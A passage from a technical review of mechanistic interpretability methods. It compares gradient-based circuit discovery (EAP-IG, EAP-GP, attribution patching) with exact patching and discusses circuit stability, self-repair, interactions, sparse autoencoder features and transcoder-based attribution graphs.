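Marks and colleagues developed the layer-by-layer version for circuits made of learned features. It moves a layer's outputs in straight lines while everything before that layer stays as in the base run. This removes the error from uneven speeds and the interactions between layers. Still, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's on their six tasks.

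They also tested a shortcut from Miller and colleagues' software that interpolates the outputs of all components in a single run. Each component's output already reflects the interpolation in earlier components, so the corruption builds up through the layers. This shortcut did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI.

EAP-GP uses the model's gradients to choose the path. It starts at the clean value and, at each step, follows the gradient that most rapidly brings the model's output closer to its corrupted output. Zhang and colleagues designed it to avoid flat stretches, where they argue that EAP-IG collects uninformative gradients. But a stretch where the output doesn't change should contribute zero to the integral, so including it isn't an error. It does waste some of the points, which matters mainly when there are only five.

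Each step in EAP-GP has length 1 regardless of how far apart the clean and corrupted values are, and the update doesn't ensure that the path ends at the corrupted value. The method then multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the two values. The score therefore isn't a path integral either, so completeness doesn't apply and there is no reason to expect the score to approach the patching effect.

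EAP-GP's circuits were more faithful than EAP-IG's in 34 of the 42 combinations of task and circuit size for GPT-2 small. The advantage was largest on subject–verb agreement, at up to 23 percentage points, and almost absent on greater-than and gender bias. But EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP, and using more than five steps sometimes made its circuits less faithful. These results support using EAP-GP to rank edges, but they don't show that it measures their effects more accurately.

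### Do the gains hold in other models?

*MIB* compares the methods on newer models and harder tasks, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It measures faithfulness for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges and computes two scores from the resulting curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The distance score is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness (lower is better), and the performance score is the area under the curve (higher is better). Each cell in the table lists the scores for EAP, EAP-IG on inputs and EAP-IG on activations, in that order.

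| Task and model | Distance | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 1.20 / 1.85 / 1.82 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 1.63 / 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.29 / 3.20 / 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 2.08 / 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 1.16 / 0.77 |
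| Colour questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 1.49 / 1.64 / 1.57 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 1.05 / 0.79 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 1.08 / 1.53 / 1.70 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 1.04 / 0.71 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.63 |

EAP-IG on inputs has a higher performance score than EAP in all 11 rows. Its distance score is better in four rows, equal in four and worse in three. The clearest improvement is on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP's performance score of 0.26 is slightly below the 0.28 for randomly scored edges.

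The difference between the two measures may come from the signs of the edge scores. For the distance score, the benchmark selects edges by the absolute size of their scores, so an important edge enters the circuit even if its sign is wrong. For the performance score, it selects the edges with the highest positive scores, so a wrong sign keeps a helpful edge out. This would explain the results if EAP often gives important edges large scores with the wrong sign.

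The distance score also gives little weight to small circuits, because it is an area over circuit size and circuits with less than 5% of the edges cover only 5% of the range. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small with up to about 6% of the edges, where the choice of method had more effect. Two methods can therefore tie in the benchmark but differ considerably at the sizes that people would try to interpret.

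The slower path through activations doesn't reliably give better circuits. It was much worse than the input path on science questions in Llama, but better at recovering a known circuit built into a small test model. In that model, its area under the curve for separating circuit edges from other edges was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the input path and 0.73 for EAP.

Small differences in implementation can also matter. Arora and colleagues point out that one-step EAP-IG differs from EAP in this benchmark because it takes the gradient at a different input, whereas the two are identical in Hanna and colleagues' formula.

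### How much do the circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether different samples of prompts give roughly the same circuit. They first measured how much each edge's score varied between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half of the mean for exact patching, and often larger than the mean for EAP.

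An edge's effect therefore differs between prompts, and the gradient estimate adds variation. But this variation alone doesn't make an average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Circuits are less stable than averages because a small change in an edge's score can move it across the cut-off.

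To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, ran EAP-IG on each version, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The mean index was 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. For example, two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have roughly this overlap. The mean was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement. The Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2 small.

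They also varied the settings while keeping the data fixed. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their reference was a 28-edge circuit found by EAP-IG on inputs, with the values from outside the circuit averaged over many prompts. When they took those values from the corrupted prompts instead, they found 16 edges, all in the reference circuit. When they also combined the scores with a median instead of a sum, they found 10 edges, only 3 of them in the reference circuit. EAP-IG on activations gave 17 edges, 4 of them in the reference circuit.

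All of these circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so two settings that perform equally well may not have found the same mechanism. On IOI, the circuits in the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their low overlap is less informative, because none of them reproduced the behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index over 100 resamples is at least 0.8. The average EAP-IG circuit in their study falls below that threshold.

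Finding circuits for single prompts is even harder. Wu and Barez found that 1,000-edge EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small recovered about 65% of the model's IOI performance when they averaged the scores over the dataset, but less than 50% when they made a separate circuit for each prompt. In one case, the circuit from a prompt failed to explain that prompt, while circuits from some of its paraphrases explained it well. Averaging probably dilutes edges that score highly on only a few prompts.

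How much circuits overlap across examples depends heavily on the unit of analysis. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made a separate EAP-IG circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of components. They then measured what share of each circuit's components appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 89% when the components were heads and whole MLP layers, but 4% when they were individual neurons.

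A circuit can be stable across examples and still differ from the one another method finds. In one comparison, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

### Doing without the corrupted prompt

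*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make circuits more consistent by removing the corrupted prompt, which is one source of variation. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, compares paraphrases of the clean prompt instead. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over the paraphrases of each example. For each attention or MLP layer, it uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these averaged gradients. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it contributes strongly to those directions and the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

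On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method performed about as well as EAP and its variants, or better. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads it ranked highest on IOI all belonged to the published circuit. This supports the top of the ranking but doesn't show that the method recovers the whole 26-head circuit. The evaluation still requires corrupted prompts, because it replaces the selected components with their corrupted values and measures how quickly performance changes.

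The method doesn't require choosing a path between two prompts, but it still relies on gradients at the prompts themselves. If a component is in a flat region on every paraphrase, its gradient would be small each time, so averaging would not reveal it. Averaging should reduce variation from wording, and EAP-IG scores could also be averaged over paraphrases.

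## Does accuracy for single components carry over to whole circuits?

Researchers score components one at a time, but they test a circuit by replacing everything outside it at once. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, each at particular token positions. These make up 1.1% of the head-position pairs in GPT-2 small, and the test replaces the other 98.9% with average values. A head's patching effect is measured while the other heads work normally, so even exact effects for every head may not predict the result of the test.

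Let δᵢ be the change in component i, and let Hᵢⱼ be the block of the Hessian that pairs components i and j. If the metric is quadratic, replacing a set of components changes it by

Σᵢ ∇ᵢM · δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Attribution patching gives the first sum. Patching each component exactly and adding the results gives the first two sums. The cross terms in the last sum appear only when two components change together. Keeping 26 whole heads out of 144 means replacing 118, which form 6,903 pairs. If each head had an effect of −0.01 on its own and each pair had an interaction of −0.001, the single effects would add up to −1.2 and the interactions to −6.9.

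### AND and OR

Suppose two heads have values a and b, both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. An AND gate, M = ab, needs both heads, while an OR gate, M = a + b − ab, needs only one. These gates change gradually between 0 and 1. Sharp versions jump at a threshold, such as σ(10(a + b − 1.5)) for AND and σ(10(a + b − 0.5)) for OR, where σ is the sigmoid. The true patching effects of the gradual and sharp versions differ by at most 0.02, but their gradients can differ by much more.

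| Gate and base run | Patch one head | Patch both heads | Gradient estimate for one head, gradual gate | Gradient estimate for one head, sharp gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| AND, clean | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.07 |
| OR, corrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| OR, clean | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 |

As with the logic gates earlier, patching one component at a time misses AND gates when starting from the corrupted run and OR gates when starting from the clean run. A researcher who patches corrupted values into the clean run would therefore leave both heads of an OR gate out of the circuit. The circuit test then replaces both heads at once, and the metric falls from 1 to 0.

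Exact patching leads to the same mistake. The gradual gates are linear in each head, so the gradient matches the effect of patching a single head in every row, including the rows where that effect is misleading. Linearization adds an error only for the sharp gates, where the gradient also underestimates effects that exact patching would find.

Integrated gradients on the joint path gives each head a score of about ½ for both gates, whichever run is the base, as it did for the product earlier. Five points are enough to get 0.50 for the sharp AND gate and 0.49 for the sharp OR gate. This may be one reason EAP-IG finds good circuits with scores that don't match the patching effects. But two heads that each add ½ to the metric would get the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores whether there is a gate.

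Patching in both directions reveals the interaction. Each head has two effects, one from inserting its clean value into the corrupted run and one from inserting its corrupted value into the clean run. These effects sum to −1 for the AND gate, 1 for the OR gate and 0 if the heads don't interact. In general, the sum is minus the total of a component's interactions with everything else that differs between the runs, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

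### Heads that take over

GPT-2 small's backup name movers, the heads that take over when a name mover fails, are a real case of redundancy.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. At the last token, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the change in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is its output's contribution to the logit without passing through later layers.

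If later layers didn't change their outputs in response, removing a layer would lower the logit by exactly the amount that layer directly adds. But later layers did compensate, most strongly when a middle layer was removed. They then restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the answer, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally push the top answer's logit down and now pushed it down less. Researchers had suspected that models learn backup behaviour from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This model was trained without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause.

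*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The final normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

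They argue that circuit discovery can still work when self-repair is incomplete, because a few components matter far more than the rest. A head whose effect shrinks from 2.0 to 0.6 still ranks above hundreds of heads with effects near 0.05, but a head whose effect shrinks from 0.15 to 0.045 may drop out. If repair is complete, even the most important head disappears from the ranking.

Some self-repair comes from heads other than backup heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for removing GPT-2 small's three name movers to two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that normally lower the right name's logit. These heads suppress the name less because there is less of it in the residual stream.

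This kind of compensation can be completely linear. Suppose a head adds 1 to the metric and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Setting the head to zero changes the metric by −0.3, and setting the neuron to zero changes it by 0.7. These effects add up to 0.4, but setting both to zero changes the metric by −0.3. The gradient estimates of the single effects are exact, but their sum is wrong because setting the neuron to zero removes one of the routes through which the head affects the metric.

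Newer models may have more compensation of this kind than GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs even without patching. This happened in five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions.

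Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobians of layers in Llama 3.1 8B to measure how each layer responds to the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. Many of these directions had a value near −1, meaning the next layer removes what the previous one added. Others had a value near 0.5, meaning the next layer reinforces them. A patch to one layer can therefore have a small effect because the next layer removes most of the change.

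### Can a gradient find a head that patching misses?

If Nanda's explanation for the high gradient scores of backup heads is right, gradients can reveal redundant heads that patching misses. Nanda didn't test this in a separate experiment, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the compensation curve.

A small model shows when the argument works. Let a be the name mover's contribution, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. When the name mover loses an amount d, the backup adds r(d), so the metric is

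M = a + r(1 − a)

Suppose the backup compensates fully, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Patching the name mover from 1 to 0 then has no effect. Attribution patching from the clean run estimates r′(0) − 1, which depends on how the backup responds to slight damage:

| Backup's response to slight damage | r′(0) | Patching effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| In proportion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
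| Stronger than in proportion | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the backup responds only to large damage, Nanda is right, and the gradient estimate equals the name mover's direct effect. If the backup overcompensates for small damage, the gradient picks out the name mover but gives its effect the wrong sign. If the backup compensates in proportion to the damage, the gradient misses the name mover, just as patching does.

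Some evidence suggests that the response is roughly proportional. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was approximately linear in the direct effect of the layer they removed, which explained 92% of the variation at layer 23. But they compared different prompts, so the relationship could look linear even if the response to gradual damage on each prompt were curved.

Patrawala and colleagues came closer to a direct test by scaling one layer's output from zero to double its normal size and measuring the next layer's response. The cosine similarity between the two outputs changed almost linearly. Cosine similarity measures direction, not the effect on a logit, and neither experiment tested GPT-2's backup name movers. Still, the results give little reason to rely on gradients to expose redundant heads.

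The backup head itself is harder to find. If it is inactive in both the clean and corrupted runs, its output hardly changes between them, so attribution patching and EAP-IG both give it a score close to zero, however many gradients they average. Exact patching does too, because it replaces the head's output with a nearly identical one. To find the head, a researcher has to remove the name movers and then score the remaining heads again.

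Rescoring also helps with the OR gate. Ranking heads once from the clean run removes both of the gate's heads. If the researcher removes only one and then recomputes the scores, the other becomes necessary and scores −1. ACDC can keep one of the two this way because it tests edges in a graph it has already pruned, and the order of the tests determines which one it keeps. Gradient methods could also rescore after each round of pruning, although a sharp gate would still cause underestimates.

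### How additive are the effects?

Subsampling and the block method assume additivity, so their success in finding important components might suggest that interactions are weak. Kramár and colleagues recommend the block method for a single prompt pair and subsampling for many pairs when gradients are probably unreliable, as they are for whole layers.

A method that patches small random sets of components can work well even if additivity fails in a circuit test, because the bias from interactions is proportional to the share of components patched. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.3 and its interactions with the other components add up to −1. With 1% of the other components patched, its measured effect is 0.29. With 95% patched, as in a test of a small circuit, it is −0.65.

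Zhang and colleagues measured strong interactions between heads in Qwen3-8B, which are a more direct reason for concern. A prediction of what happens to a whole circuit has to include these interactions, which a correction for single patching effects has to leave out.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, propose a way to give interactions scores of their own. Their method divides a function's value into its average over a dataset, a contribution from each input, a contribution from each pair, and so on. For the product xy, the pair's contribution at the values x₀ and y₀ is

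(x₀ − average of x)(y₀ − average of y) − covariance of x and y

Suppose a function outputs xy, where x and y are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, of which ¼ comes from the average, ¼ from x alone, ¼ from y alone and ¼ from their interaction. A list of separate scores for x and y would leave out the interaction. The same method can represent a backup head in a model as an interaction with the name movers. MacLeod and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' experiments had in effect already found this interaction to be large.

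Scoring every pair is rarely practical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 528 million pairs of edges. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quicker check: remove a set of components together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A difference proves that the components interact, but if there is none, they either don't interact or their interactions cancel.

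The same check can separate errors caused by linearization from errors that exact patching also makes. Suppose the gradient scores of ten heads add up to −1.2, their exact patching effects add up to −2.0, and patching all ten together changes the metric by −5.0. Linearization accounts for 0.8 of the 3.8 gap between the summed gradient scores and the joint effect, and exact patching would remove that part. The other 3.0 comes from interactions between heads, including any cases where patching one head overwrites another's effect, so more accurate scores for single heads wouldn't reduce it. The check takes 11 patched runs for each prompt pair.

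### Faithfulness depends on how it is measured

Whether a circuit looks right can also depend on how the researcher tests it. Li and Subramani cite *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), as evidence that standard measures are fragile. Results depend on choices such as what to substitute for the components left out of the circuit and how to average over prompts.

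Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names as replacement values. One name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so averages over IOI prompts would have preserved that information, and the circuit would have received part of the answer from components outside it. The researchers also tried setting components to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value.

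The replacement also changes the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The final normalising factor fell on 91% of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. The residual stream is divided by this factor, so a smaller factor scales up the contributions of the remaining components.

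In a circuit test, this can happen with hundreds of components at once. Suppose the circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and the components outside it contribute nothing. If replacing those components shortens the final residual stream by 20%, the logit difference rises to 3.75 and faithfulness to 1.25, even though the circuit's own output hasn't changed.

Averaging can hide errors as well. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit gives 1 and 5, the circuit's average is also 3. Faithfulness based on the average is then a perfect 1, even though the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts. Measuring the error on each prompt would reveal this. These problems affect every circuit, whether it was found with gradients or exact patching.

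A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of what the model uses for the task. For example, a circuit without the backup heads can reproduce normal behaviour perfectly. But if a researcher removes the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, the model partly recovers and the circuit doesn't. Wang and colleagues' circuit did better on completeness tests than a simpler faithful circuit, but it failed the hardest of them.

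### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They built each task's circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of its single-example circuits, then set all of these components to zero at once.

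The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without the circuits of other tasks. In percentage points, the averages were:

| Unit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers, which were very consistent across examples, were therefore hardly specific to any one task. Removing them usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so they mattered, but for nearly every task. Neuron circuits were much more specific but far less consistent.

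MLP layers explain much of the overlap. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers. The addition circuit was more task-specific than the others. When Li and Subramani compared it with the other circuits one at a time and removed only the addition components that the other circuit lacked, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

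Linearization probably isn't the main reason for the low specificity. EAP-IG selects an MLP layer because its output differs between two matched prompts, and that difference may be a small part of what the layer does. Setting the layer's output to zero also removes everything else it does, which would damage other tasks even if exact patching had selected the layer. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average values instead of zeros, but an average also removes information used in other tasks. Replacing the output with its value on the matched corrupted prompt would be a narrower test of the difference that EAP-IG scored.

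The choice of gradient method still matters. EAP-IG and RelP scores for heads and MLP layers on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so at least one method must often rank components differently from exact patching. Li and Subramani didn't include exact patching in the comparison, so their results don't show which method is closer to it.

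## Does the approximation hold for learned features as well as heads and neurons?

Heads and whole MLP layers take part in many different tasks, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so circuits built from them are hard to read. Many researchers therefore use features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation x, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, as

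x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each feature vᵢ is a fixed direction, and its coefficient fᵢ is zero on most tokens. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with one SAE for the embeddings and three for each layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which makes about 620,000 features per token. Only about 1,900 of these are active at a typical token, and patching a feature that is off in both runs has no effect. But patching the active ones one at a time over ten tokens would still take about 19,000 runs, and there are far more edges than features. Attribution patching can score every feature at once.

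### Feature scores and real patches

The gradient for a feature follows from the gradient for the activation. As Marks and colleagues note, the chain rule gives the slope of the metric with respect to fᵢ as ∇ₓM · vᵢ, so the attribution patching score is

(fᵢ in the source run − fᵢ in the base run) × (∇ₓM · vᵢ)

The slope is well defined even when the feature is off in the base run, because it describes how the model would respond if someone added a little of the feature's direction. The error ε gets a score the same way, as one large component.

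Marks and colleagues also used integrated gradients with ten points. They moved all the features in an SAE together, so each feature's score includes a share of its interactions with the others.

They compared both estimates with exact patching at each layer of the residual stream, attention and MLPs, using 30 sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". A single gradient was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients corrected much of this. Nanda had found a single gradient inaccurate in the same places when patching whole components in GPT-2 small, so using features doesn't remove the problem.

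Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, set single features to zero in four combinations of model and SAE. When this had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's sign 91% to 97% of the time. This is a lenient test, since an estimate can have the right sign and still be ten times too small.

The approximation may be accurate for single features mainly because each is a small part of the activation. Suppose an activation moves a distance of 1, and curvature adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 to the metric beyond what the gradient predicts. If 100 features each account for a hundredth of the move in the same direction, the curvature error for each feature alone is ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005, which adds up to 0.005 across all 100. The other 0.495 comes from interactions between the features. Dividing an activation into smaller parts therefore makes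 the individual scores more accurate without making their sum a better prediction of the joint effect.

Whole circuits therefore still need to be tested. Marks and colleagues did this by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values, although they left out the first third of each circuit because early features depend on the exact words. About 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 and 50,000. The comparison gives features an advantage, because an error term can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance.

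In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues removed many features at once to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then used gradients to find a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. On biographies with an equal number of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while how often the classifier's predictions matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This shows that the gradients identified many of the right features, but the experiment didn't test whether they accurately estimated the size of each feature's effect.

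### Features that switch on

Features add a nonlinearity that heads don't have. An SAE computes a score for each feature, then applies an activation function that sets low scores to zero. With a ReLU, the feature's coefficient is zero until the score becomes positive, then rises with a slope of 1. If the feature is off in one run and on in the other, the path between the runs crosses this kink.

Many SAEs, including the ones used for Gemma-2-2B, use a JumpReLU instead. It keeps the coefficient at zero until the score reaches a threshold, where the coefficient jumps to the full score.

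| Activation function | Change in score | True change in coefficient | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU | 2 to −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients handles the kink but misses the jump, however many points it uses, because the slope at each point is either 0 or 1. Its completeness guarantee doesn't apply to functions with jumps.

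The kink affects the scores of edges into a feature, but not the feature's own score, since patching sets the feature's coefficient directly and the rest of the model responds smoothly. Marks and colleagues score an edge by multiplying the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one by the slope of the metric with respect to the later feature. If the later feature is off in the base run, the first slope is zero, so the edge's score is zero even if the patch would switch the later feature on.

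The kink comes from the SAE rather than the model. The SAE's features and error term always add up to the real activation, so when a feature switches on, the error term changes to compensate. A graph that treats the error term as a separate, fixed component leaves out this compensation.

A third design, TopK, keeps only the k features with the highest positive scores, so one feature can switch another off. Suppose k is 2 and the scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention raises the third score to 3.1, the third feature's coefficient goes from 0 to 3.1 and the second's goes from 3.0 to 0. A gradient predicts no change in either. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) proposes a graph that predicts such switches exactly whenever the computation between two layers is linear apart from a constant. But recomputing the features directly is faster for the numbers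 of interventions the paper timed.

### Building a linear model around one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a second model that matches the real one on a single prompt and in which the direct effects between features are exactly linear. This avoids linearizing the real model between two inputs. They call the resulting diagrams attribution graphs and use them to study an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

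MLP layers are the main obstacle to such a model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder's features replace the neurons, so a path from one feature to the next no longer passes through any neuron's activation function. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses a similar approach in GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

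For a given prompt, they make three changes to the real model:

1. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's features and add a constant error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt.
2. They fix every attention weight at its value on this prompt.
3. They fix the factors that layer normalisation divides by, the same simplification that RelP makes.

This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model on the prompt. As with Golden's matrices, the construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence about other inputs.

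The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a fixed weight. The edges into t add up to its score before the activation function. For example, if two features with activations of 2 and 3 feed into t with weights of 0.5 and 1, and an error term contributes 0.4, the score is 1 + 3 + 0.4 = 4.4. Halving the first feature lowers the score by exactly 0.5. Software computes these weights with backward passes, so they are still gradients, but of a linear function.

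Only the direct effects are linear. An effect that goes through an intermediate feature also passes through that feature's activation function, so it can still have a kink or a jump.

Computing the graphs is fast once the transcoders are trained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, reports times ranging from seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

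### What the graph leaves out

With attention fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it recognised that B was correct.

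Later work has started to fill this gap. Explaining an attention score requires pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between these features and adds the interactions to the graphs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that its attention is sparse. In one case, five key–query pairs accounted for 80% of the attribution between features for "large" and the answer "small".

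The transcoder's error is also unexplained. In the largest versions, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Error terms feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't tell from the graph what had led the model to refuse.

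The constant error terms also hide how much the transcoder gets wrong. Without them, and with attention allowed to change, the 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident.

### Testing the graphs on the real model

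A graph that describes the substitute model perfectly can still be wrong about the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches an MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole substitute model matches the original). It argues that perturbing the two models should also have the same effect.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the approximation on learned features by removing each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, from the real 18-layer model. They compared the resulting change in each later feature with the removed feature's influence on it in the graph, including indirect paths. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. This supports the graphs' ranking of influences, but both quantities were absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects had the right sign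 or size.

Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the real and replacement models in the same way and compared the resulting changes in the models' internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length, so most of the replacement model's error at this point came from the direction of the change rather than its size. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the size eventually became much less accurate than the direction. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause.

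The tests were easier to pass than they may seem, because the researchers also fixed the attention patterns in the real model. The results therefore exclude any effect a perturbation would have had through attention. With attention fixed, the experiment applies the same linear weights that the graph was built from, so the direct edges are almost certain to be confirmed and only the indirect effects are a real test.

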